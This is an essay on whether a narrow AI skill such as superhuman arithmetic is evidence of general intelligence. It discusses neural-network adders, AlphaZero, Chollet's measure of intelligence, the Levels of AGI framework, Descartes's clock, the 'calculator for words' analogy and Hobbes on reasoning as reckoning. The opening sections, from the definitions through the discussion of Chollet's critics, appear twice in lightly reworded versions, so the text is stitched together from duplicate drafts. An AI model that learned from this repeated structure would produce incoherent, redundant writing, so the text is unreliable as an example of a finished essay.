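# Does a narrow skill generalise? Learning systems, general reasoning and the calculator comparison

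## What do "narrow skill", "general ability" and "generalisation" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much one impressive performance tells us about a system's other abilities. A program that beats the world's best chess players may have learned something that applies widely, or it may have learned only chess. Sceptics often point to the pocket calculator, which outdoes every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. People also infer from one silly mistake that a system has no real intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that a high IQ-test score doesn't justify assuming abilities beyond that kind of test, and that an obvious blunder doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

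Part of this dispute is about definitions. A narrow skill is competence at one task or a small family of similar tasks. General ability is competence across many unlike tasks, including ones the system never practised. It comes in degrees, since no finite system succeeds at everything, and humans are very bad at many tasks. Whether it is one ability or a bundle of separate ones is a further question. A narrow AI performs a small, fixed range of tasks, however well, so a chess program that no human can beat is still narrow.

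Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both definitions compare AI with people, but generality alone doesn't require that comparison. A system could be competent across a very wide range of tasks and still be worse than a person at most of them.

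### Teaching a machine to add

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training or practice material. How hard this is depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones, and addition gives a clear example of such differences.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which training tunes using examples. Suppose we train a small one to add two-digit numbers. If we write 7 as 07, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. We train the network on 8,000 of them, picked at random, and test it on the other 2,000. The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come, so it includes the 2,000 test pairs too.

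*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical theory for predicting when a learner that has seen a random sample can expect few errors on new cases from the same distribution. There is no general guarantee if the new cases come from a different distribution.

Even on the easy test, though, a perfect score may mean only that the unseen sums contained hardly anything new. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that adding column by column takes only 200 facts, each of which links two digits and a possible incoming carry to the digit to write down and the carry to pass on. A random 80% of the pairs already contains all 200. A simple procedure that combined these facts got every held-back pair right. The same procedure scored zero when the test pairs used combinations of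 units digits that the training pairs lacked.

Shintani trained a tiny network on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and it answered 92% of them correctly. When the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, accuracy fell to 0.08%. On genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it was 0.02%. A person can easily see that 49+07 and 049+007 are the same sum, but a network has to learn it, so even this small change can push a test outside the training distribution. The network had only one layer, so these results don't show what a large model can do.

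Ten-digit sums are even further from the training examples. Researchers often define the boundary of the training distribution by length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and counts everything longer as outside the distribution. Ordinary transformers, the network design behind most of today's chatbots, struggle with these longer numbers, but not all learning systems do. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) built a network that applies one small learned rule at every position repeatedly until the answer settles. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

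Wei's adder is about as narrow as a system can be, because it has only one task, yet it generalises to new cases of that task without limit. Evidence that a system generalises is therefore not automatically evidence that it has general ability.

The next test for the adder is a word problem, such as one in which Ana has 27 stamps and buys 35 more. The adder can already do this sum, but the sum first has to be found in the sentence. The last test is a question about whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler. Carrying a skill over to similar tasks is near transfer, and carrying it over to dissimilar ones is far transfer. Longer sums would be near and the tenancy question very far. The word problem falls somewhere between, and there's no agreed border. A system can show far transfer only if it can take the distant task as input. Shintani's network can't attempt the word problem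 or the tenancy question, because it accepts at most 13 characters at a time, all of them digits or arithmetic symbols.

A language model can take any of these tests as input. It is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers, such as "62" for "27 + 35". In reinforcement learning, the system tries its own answers or actions, and the training procedure rewards success.

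To show that learning addition transfers to law, a language model would have to score better on legal questions after fine-tuning on addition than before it. Preferably, it would also score better than a copy given the same amount of training on something else. A good answer to the tenancy question after the fine-tuning is not evidence of transfer, because the model's earlier training text contained plenty of law.

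Such scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Shintani could write out the whole training distribution, but nobody can usefully do that for a model trained on a large share of the internet. Researchers therefore often have to guess whether the model saw a given question in training. This is why Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend private test sets in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that success on questions whose solutions a system has already seen is unlikely to indicate general intelligence.

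### The system, the method and the research programme

When people say that an AI "generalised", they may be referring to the trained system, the method that trained it, or the research programme that found the method. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows how much narrow skill and general ability can differ. Its neural network starts by playing at random, then plays against itself and learns from the results to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning. A search procedure uses those estimates to pick moves. The method grew out of earlier work on the board game Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, with the same network architecture and almost the same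 settings. At chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, within four hours of training.

AlphaZero's method generalised across three board games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. Each instance copes with countless positions it never met in training, but only in its own game. A network trained for shogi can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The method also needed some human help to work across games, because people had to design different input and output layers for each one.

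In a research programme, by contrast, it is people's knowledge that generalises. They can apply it to problems that no network could generalise to, but it may also have little use elsewhere. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this was true of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers had learned how to build a chess-playing program, but neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to anything but similar board games.

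Distinguishing these makes a familiar argument look much less like a disagreement. One person calls a superhuman Go program a step towards general AI, and another replies that it can't play noughts and crosses. Both can be right, because the first is talking about the method, or about what its inventors now know how to do, and the second is talking about the trained network.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

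We probably conflate the trained system with the learner because in a human being they are the same person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so if someone plays it superbly, Chollet observes, we can safely infer that they have a general ability to learn, which they must have used to acquire the skill. This inference doesn't hold for a machine that became competent some other way.

Chollet therefore separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the second. He does this because developers can give a program skill either by building in knowledge or by supplying data. When an engineer writes a chatbot's replies by hand, any intelligence at work is the engineer's. As an example of the second method, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest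 stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game without getting any better at generalising.

Addition is an even simpler example. A table with 10,000 rows gives perfect two-digit sums but contains no method of adding. A table for ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ rows and would still fail on eleven-digit numbers.

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the test situations differ from the practice ones. If two learners start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. In Chollet's formal version, the learner, called an "intelligent system", generates a "skill program", which is then frozen and tested on its own. For AlphaZero, the training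 procedure would be the intelligent system and the finished chess network the skill program.

Chollet counts something as generalisation only if it involves novelty and uncertainty, so an algorithm that someone has proved correct doesn't generalise. By that standard, a calculator isn't generalising when it adds two ten-digit numbers that no one has added before, because its designer had already ensured that it would get every such sum right. A network that worked out the rule from examples and got the same sum right would be generalising.

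Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in picking up skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more awkward objection to ARC, the set of abstract puzzles that Chollet built on the definition as a test. It warns that ARC may end up measuring aptitude at that class of puzzle, which would be a narrow skill of the kind the test was meant to exclude.

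I don't think either objection touches the distinction itself, which survives even if "intelligence" is the wrong name for the second half of it.

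## What do "narrow skill", "general ability" and "generalisation" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much one impressive performance tells us about a system's other abilities. A program that beats the world's best chess players may have learned something that helps with other tasks, or it may have learned only chess. Sceptics often point to the pocket calculator, which outdoes every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else. People also conclude from one silly mistake that a system has no real intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a high IQ-test score doesn't justify assuming abilities beyond that kind of test, and that an obvious blunder doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

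Some of this disagreement is about words. A narrow skill is competence at one task or a small family of similar tasks. General ability is competence across many unlike tasks, including tasks the system never practised. It comes in degrees, because no finite system succeeds at everything, and humans are bad at many tasks. Whether it is one ability or several separate ones is a further question. Narrow AI means a system that performs a fixed, small range of tasks, however well, so a chess program is still narrow even if no human can beat it.

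Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while the charter of the AI company OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both definitions compare AI with people, which generality alone doesn't require. A system could be competent across a very wide range of tasks and still be worse than a person at most of them.

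### Teaching a machine to add

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training or practice material. It gets harder as the new cases differ more from the old ones, and addition is a clear example.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which training adjusts using examples. Suppose we train a small one to add two-digit numbers. If we write 7 as 07, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. We train the network on 8,000 of them, picked at random, and test it on the other 2,000. The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come, so it includes the 2,000 test pairs as well as the 8,000 training pairs.

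*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes theorems on when a learner that has seen a random sample can be expected to make few errors on new cases from the same distribution. No guarantee holds in general when the test cases come from a different distribution.

Even the easy test can mislead, because a perfect score on unseen sums may mean only that they contained hardly anything new. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) points out that adding column by column takes only 200 facts, each of which links two digits and a possible incoming carry to the digit to write down and the carry to pass on. A random 80% of the pairs already contains all 200, and a simple procedure that recombined these facts got every held-back pair right. It scored zero when the test pairs used combinations of units digits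 that the training pairs lacked.

Shintani trained a tiny network on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and it added 92% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.08% when the same sums were written with an extra zero in front of each number, as 049+007 instead of 49+07. On genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it was 0.02%. The network had a single layer, so these figures are no guide to what a large model can do. They do show that a small change can push a test outside the training distribution, even when the change is an extra zero that a person would easily ignore but a network has to learn to ignore.

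Ten-digit sums are even further from the training data. Researchers often draw the boundary by length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for instance, trains networks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and counts everything longer as outside the distribution. Ordinary transformers, the network design behind most of today's chatbots, do poorly on these longer numbers, but not all learning systems do. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a network that repeatedly applies one small learned rule at every position until the answer stops changing. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy.

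Wei's adder generalises extremely well to new addition problems, even enormously long ones, but addition is its only task. Evidence that a system generalises is therefore not automatically evidence that it has general ability.

The next test for the adder is a word problem in which Ana has 27 stamps and buys 35 more. The adder would have to find the sum in the sentence. The last test is a question about whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken boiler. Carrying a skill over to similar tasks is near transfer, and carrying it over to dissimilar ones is far transfer. Longer sums would be near and the tenancy question very far. The word problem falls somewhere between, and there's no agreed border. A system can show far transfer only if it can take the distant task as input. Shintani's network can't take in the word problem or the tenancy question, because it accepts at most 13 characters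 at a time and those have to be digits or arithmetic symbols.

A language model can be given any of these tests as input. It is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers, such as "62" for "27 + 35". In reinforcement learning, the system tries its own answers or actions, and the training procedure rewards success.

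Evidence that training on addition transfers to law would be a language model scoring better on legal questions after fine-tuning on addition than before it, and preferably better than a copy that had the same amount of training on something else. A good answer to the tenancy question after the fine-tuning is no evidence of transfer, since the model's earlier training text contained plenty of law.

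Such scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test and compare systems. Shintani could write out the whole training distribution, but nobody can usefully do that for a model trained on a large share of the internet, so researchers often have to guess whether a given question was unseen. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend private test sets in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They argue that success on questions whose solutions were in the training material is unlikely to indicate general intelligence.

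### The system, the method and the research programme

When people say that an AI "generalised", they may be referring to the trained system, the method that trained it, or the research programme that found the method. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, shows how much they can differ. It starts with a network that plays at random. The network plays games against itself and learns from the results to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to pick moves. The method grew out of earlier work on the board game Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well, with the same network architecture and almost the same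 settings. Within four hours of training on chess, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

AlphaZero's training method generalised across three board games, but the trained systems did not generalise in that sense. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. Each one can handle countless positions it never met in training, but only in its own game. A network trained for shogi can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Even the method needed some human help, since people had to design different input and output layers for each game.

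In a research programme, the researchers' knowledge is what generalises, and they can apply it to problems that no network could generalise to. That knowledge may also transfer very little. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers had learned how to build a chess-playing program, but neither the program nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games.

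Two people who seem to disagree about a superhuman Go program can both be right, because they are talking about different things. One calls the program a step towards general AI, and is talking about the method or about what its inventors now know how to do. The other replies that it can't play noughts and crosses, and is talking about the trained network.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

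We probably conflate the trained system with the learner because in humans they are the same person. Chollet observes that if someone plays chess superbly, we can safely infer that they have a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used that ability to learn it. We can't infer the same of a machine that became competent some other way.

Chollet therefore separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills, and reserves the word "intelligence" for the second, because developers can raise a system's skill without making it more efficient at learning new ones. They can build the knowledge in, as when an engineer writes a chatbot's replies by hand, but then any intelligence involved is the engineer's. They can also supply large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations along with the right action for each, and handles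 a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would not have changed.

Addition is a simpler example. A lookup table with 10,000 rows can give the correct sum for any two numbers of up to two digits without containing a method of adding. A table for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ rows and would still fail on eleven-digit numbers.

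Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from the practice situations to the test ones. If two learners start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In Chollet's formal version, the learner is an "intelligent system" that generates a "skill program", which is then frozen and tested on its own. For AlphaZero, the training procedure would be the intelligent system and the finished chess network would be the skill program.

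For Chollet, generalisation requires novelty and uncertainty, so an algorithm that someone has proved correct doesn't generalise. By that standard, a calculator isn't generalising even when it adds two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added before, because its designer's method already determined the answer. A network that learned the rule from examples would be generalising if it gave the same answer.

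*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in picking up skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more awkward objection that ARC, the set of abstract puzzles Chollet built on his definition, may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle. If so, the test would measure a narrow skill, which it was designed to avoid. Still, being quick to gain new skills is different from having a skill, even if "intelligence" is the wrong name for that quickness.

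### Where "Levels of AGI" puts the calculator

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, set out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades systems on what they can do rather than how they learn. It uses two scales. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given standard. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few of them doesn't raise it.

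| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | (no threshold) | calculator software, compilers | people doing piecework online, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | level with an unskilled person, or a little better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen | none |
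| 4: Exceptional | top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The ratings date from September 2023, and the left-hand column has aged better than the right. Its top row is odd because Morris and colleagues put calculator software there, in Level 0, as "Narrow Non-AI". On performance alone, it would be at the bottom of the table, in Level 5, next to AlphaZero. They classified it by the kind of system it is. The division between AI and non-AI doesn't depend on whether a system learned its skill, since Deep Blue is at Level 4 and relied on chess knowledge that experts had put in by hand.

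Two columns are also a coarse way to record generality, which comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five grades instead. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the earlier scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general.

In Google DeepMind's own follow-up, Burnell and colleagues propose a profile rather than a single rating. They would test a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and calculate what share of a sample of adults it outperforms on each. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a language model that can use a calculator would get ten-digit sums right regardless of what the network itself had learned about addition. They acknowledge that this is awkward, and compare it to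 deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

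## What is the calculator comparison meant to prove, and does it?

People use the calculator comparison to argue for different things. Most often, they use it to argue that a machine can beat everyone at one task and still have no general ability. René Descartes made a version of this argument in Part Five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), using a clock as his example.

### Descartes's clock

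Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real person from a very good mechanical imitation. One was conversation. He could imagine a machine that cries out when touched, but not one that arranges words to answer whatever people say to it, as even the dullest person can. The other was breadth. A machine might do several things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation. He thought a machine would need a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life.

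Descartes then applied the breadth test to animals. Some do certain things better than we do, but he denied that this proves they have minds. If it did, he argued, they would have more mind than any of us and would beat us at everything too. He added that a clock is made only of wheels and springs, yet it measures time more accurately than we can.

The clock does show that outdoing people at one thing doesn't prove a mind. But Descartes also concluded from the animals' mixture of strengths and weaknesses that they have no reason at all. To get there, he needed the extra assumption that reason works equally well everywhere, so that anything that used reason to beat us at one task would beat us at all of them. People don't fit this assumption, since a chess grandmaster can beat almost everyone at chess by thinking and still be a bad cook.

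Passing one of his two tests also no longer implies passing the other. Language models can reply to more or less anything people say to them, whether or not their abilities are broad. And engineers long ago built computers that take on a new task when someone loads a new program, without rearranging any parts.

### From the clock to the calculator

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that bats interpret sonar better than we do, calculators beat us at arithmetic and chess programs beat us at chess. He expected the list of such tasks to grow. But he was writing about machines with enough general intelligence to replace people in all areas, and he listed the narrow cases to set them aside. He wasn't arguing that we can learn nothing about a system's other abilities from its success at one task.

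Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also use the calculator in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* arguing that today's language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They accept that no exact threshold exists, so they start from clear cases. In a sentence quoted by *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they say that humans are the model case of general intelligence and that a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at calculation.

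On their account, the calculator lacks breadth. They require strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and count both calculators and chess programs as narrow. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, they sort the evidence into levels. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged in early 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two levels.

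The calculator, the sceptics' favourite example, also appears in an argument for one of the boldest claims about AI. The two uses are compatible. A calculator lacks general ability because it has only one skill. A system that can translate, write code and do olympiad mathematics has many skills, so if it falls short of general intelligence, it must be for some other reason.

### What one counterexample can prove

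We can write the calculator argument like this:

1. A calculator is better than every person at arithmetic.
2. A calculator has no general ability.
3. So a system can be better than every person at a task without having general ability.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows. It refutes the claim that anything superhuman at one task must have general ability, because a claim about *anything* fails if there is a single exception. But hardly anyone makes that claim outright. What people usually want from the argument is a further step:

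4. So this system's success at its task is no evidence that it has general ability.

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) comes close to step 4. It accepts that when a person passes the bar exam, the understanding needed to pass carries over to legal practice, but it argues that when a language model passes, the exam measures only performance on the exam. According to the article, taking the score as a sign that the machine has become more human-like is a category error, comparable to a mistake about a calculator.

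Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because evidence can fall short of proof. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though street cleaners wet pavements too. Similarly, success at a task is evidence of general ability if general systems succeed at it more often than narrow ones do. The calculator shows that at least one narrow system succeeds at arithmetic, but not how often narrow systems succeed at other tasks.

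Suppose there are 100 systems, of which 10 are general and 90 are narrow. If we pick one at random, the chance that it's general is 10%. Now suppose that 9 of the 10 general systems can pass a certain exam, and so can 9 of the 90 narrow ones. If we learn that our system passed, it must be one of these 18, half of which are general. The chance that it's general has risen from 10% to 50%, even though nine narrow systems can also pass and each is as good a counterexample as the calculator.

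Skill at arithmetic, by contrast, might not be evidence of generality. Suppose that 9 of the 10 general systems are excellent at it, and so are 81 of the 90 narrow ones. If our system is excellent at arithmetic, it's one of 90, of which 9 are general, so the chance that it's general is still 10%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of general systems that succeed ÷ share of narrow systems that succeed)

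The odds start at 1 to 9 in both cases. For the exam, the ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which makes the odds even. For arithmetic, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Step 4 is true only when this ratio is 1 or lower, and you can't tell whether it is from the example of one calculator.

Arithmetic is a poor example to generalise from, because it's about the easiest impressive skill to build into a narrow device. The essay *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* points out that you can build a basic electronic calculator in a weekend, whereas people struggle to learn arithmetic. It calls it strange that so many people expect an artificial intelligence to have every skill that computers have. If general minds are often bad at arithmetic, superhuman arithmetic might even be slight evidence against a system being general.

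For any other skill, we need to ask how easily a narrow system could have it, and our answer can reasonably change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Bostrom's observation that people regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. Some of them were probably moving the goalposts, but anyone who learns that a narrow program can play superb chess should take the next chess program as weaker evidence of general reasoning than they would have before.

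The bar exam is harder to judge. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers design language models to produce text that resembles the product of thought, so using such text to test whether the models think is circular. On this view, a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but calling this knowledge is a further inference. This is a good point, because if engineers train a system to produce exactly what the test looks for, a system without general ability becomes more likely to pass, and the ratio falls, though not necessarily to 1.

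The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the Daily Nous post, offers a counterexample that is broad as well as skilled. In principle, a large enough look-up table could handle any task done through typed questions and answers, and nobody would call the table intelligent. People often reply that it would have to be bigger than the visible universe. Maudlin thinks its size is irrelevant, because the example only has to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent.

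Maudlin's table does show that, so it is a problem for Chen and colleagues' argument in a way the calculator isn't. But it is only a counterexample. Nobody could build the table, so we can be confident that a real system that gives good answers on every subject isn't looking them all up in a complete table. The table also bears on whether a system is *intelligent* rather than on what it can do, since the table can answer your questions.

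Maudlin thinks we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and that we should use everything we know when we do, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery shop is fruit, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. He thinks we should apply the same caution to a computer system built by a large team of engineers. On this view, the calculator's history matters as well as its performance, and the main objection to the calculator argument is about that history.

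### "A calculator for words"

Others play language models down by calling them calculators for words, but the people who made the phrase popular were mostly talking about schools. In January 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT was released, Romero (2023) collected several early versions in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*. Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor at Stanford, had predicted that ChatGPT would be "the calculator for writing". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pointed out that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested in mathematics. That June, Altman told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words", again arguing that teaching and assessment would have to change (The Japan Times, 2023).

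In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wanted to stop people using language models as search engines. A model can't store every fact in its training text, but it will answer any question, sometimes by making the answer up. Willison advised giving the model the text to work on, as one gives a calculator the numbers, and then having it summarise an essay, for instance, or pull the main claims out of an article. This is practical advice, and it doesn't imply that the model's abilities are narrow.

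Andy Baio pointed out to Willison that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a language model's reply varies between runs. Willison agreed. Anthony Bucci's more fundamental objection, which Willison added to the post later that year, is that a calculator has well-defined uses and predictable behaviour, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended and nobody has specified them. *Is the 'Calculator for Words' analogy useful for communicating about LLMs?* (2024) weighs the two positions and concludes that the analogy works well as a warning against treating a chatbot like a search engine, but poorly as a guide to using one well.

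Bucci's objection matters most for the question of generality. Willison's own examples of calculating with words include answering questions about a document, suggesting titles, turning a text into a rap battle and writing a fundraising script. People also use words to practise law, teach chemistry and plan holidays. Words cover a wider domain than arithmetic, so a machine as good with words as a calculator is with numbers would be very general.

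Two Australian academics took up the argument in 2025. In *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, Rodriguez Louro (2025) listed five differences between calculators and generative AI. Calculators don't invent things or try to persuade anyone, they don't raise serious ethical problems about labour and resources, they don't threaten people's autonomy, and they have no social or linguistic bias. These four differences are about reliability and harm, and a narrow system could differ from a calculator in all of them. The fifth is that calculators aren't "everything machines". Rodriguez Louro notes that a chatbot can, in one sitting, help edit a novel, write code for an app and draw up a psychological profile of someone you like.

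Eldin Milak of Curtin University accepted much of this criticism but thought it would be a mistake to drop the analogy. In an article that ScienceAlert republished, Milak argued that the practice of calculating matters, not the plastic object. English speakers say "salt and pepper" and "strong tea", and they find "pepper and salt" and "powerful tea" odd because they have heard them less often. For Milak, human language use therefore rests on a kind of statistics, and language models calculate similar statistics. Milak wrote that generative AI is "always just calculating", and that a model can work out that "love" tends to go with "I" and "you" without being an "I" or understanding love.

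The comparison doesn't justify the word "just". Weather models and chess programs both calculate but can do very different things, so knowing that a machine calculates tells us very little about what it can do. If people also choose their words by a kind of calculation, as Milak's account of human speech suggests, then calculating can't be what rules out understanding. Milak also argues that the models have no direct access to the knowledge, behaviour and emotions that their text is about. That may be a good reason to deny that they understand, but it doesn't depend on the calculator comparison.

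A better way to make the deflationary case is to show that we can explain the machine's output without supposing any intelligence. *Electronic Articulators*, a post on the blog Inframethodology, starts with a paper bag. If you put two apples in it and then two more, it holds four apples, but the bag hasn't added anything. The post then asks whether an electronic calculator is any different. The question is fair, because an engineer can explain completely how a calculator gets from 2 + 2 to 4 without mentioning intelligence. Nobody can yet give an equally complete explanation of how a large language model gets from a question about a broken boiler to a correct answer about tenancy law. Until someone does, the paper bag only illustrates the kind of explanation the deflationary case needs for language models.

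### Reasoning as reckoning

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting. He would not have thought that calling something a calculator played it down. Arithmetic was only one of his examples. Geometers add and subtract lines and angles. Logicians add two names to make a statement, two statements to make a syllogism, and several syllogisms to make a demonstration. Lawyers add laws to facts to find out what is right and wrong in people's actions. For example, adding the law that tenants are entitled to repairs to the fact that Ana is a tenant gives the conclusion that Ana is entitled to repairs.

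If Hobbes was right, arithmetic is only one branch of calculation, and a pocket calculator is narrow because it calculates only with numbers. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* describes even narrower machines, which can add only numbers between twenty and thirty.) So "it only calculates" would be no objection to a machine that also calculated with laws and facts.

But a machine that adds numbers well isn't necessarily on its way to adding up laws. Hobbes thought that reasoning has to start from settled definitions before it can move from one consequence to the next. With numbers, people have already agreed on the definitions, and a calculator does only the part that comes after. With Ana's boiler, most of the work may lie in deciding whether the fault counts as the landlord's responsibility and whether the lease changes anything. Once that's settled, the "addition" is easy.

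Hobbes thought all reasoning was calculation, but he didn't expect skill with numbers to carry over to other reasoning by itself. Most people, he wrote, can reason a little way, "as in numbering to some degree", but it's of little use to them in ordinary life, where they rely on experience, memory and luck. So one can believe that all reasoning is calculation and still accept everything the calculator argument proves. A person or a machine can master one task and still be unable to do another that calls for the same kind of operation.

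### Does it matter that a calculator was built and not taught?

Engineers already knew how to add and built the method into the calculator, so it did not have to learn. In a software calculator, according to the newsletter Normcore Tech, programmers write the methods for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the hardest part is representing numbers correctly and covering all the awkward cases by hand. A language model gets from "2+2" to "4" by a far more complicated route, and no programmer wrote out the steps.

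Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, gives several examples of tools that replace human thought without doing any thinking. Someone who toasts bread over a fire has to keep watching it and adjusting its position. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time, so nobody has to judge where to hold it or for how long. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of what rabbits look like, but with a rabbit-shaped mould you can make one by pouring. All the knowledge of rabbits is in the shape of the mould, and Grace doubts that anyone would call the mould artificial intelligence.

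Grace also explains why we make such tools. Flexible intelligence is useful for many problems, so people tend to use it on a problem they haven't met before. If the same problem keeps coming up, it can be worth building an inflexible system that does exactly what's needed, so that the intelligence can be used for something else. A pocket calculator fits this description. People often needed to do sums, so engineers designed a machine to do them, and people no longer have to work them out themselves.

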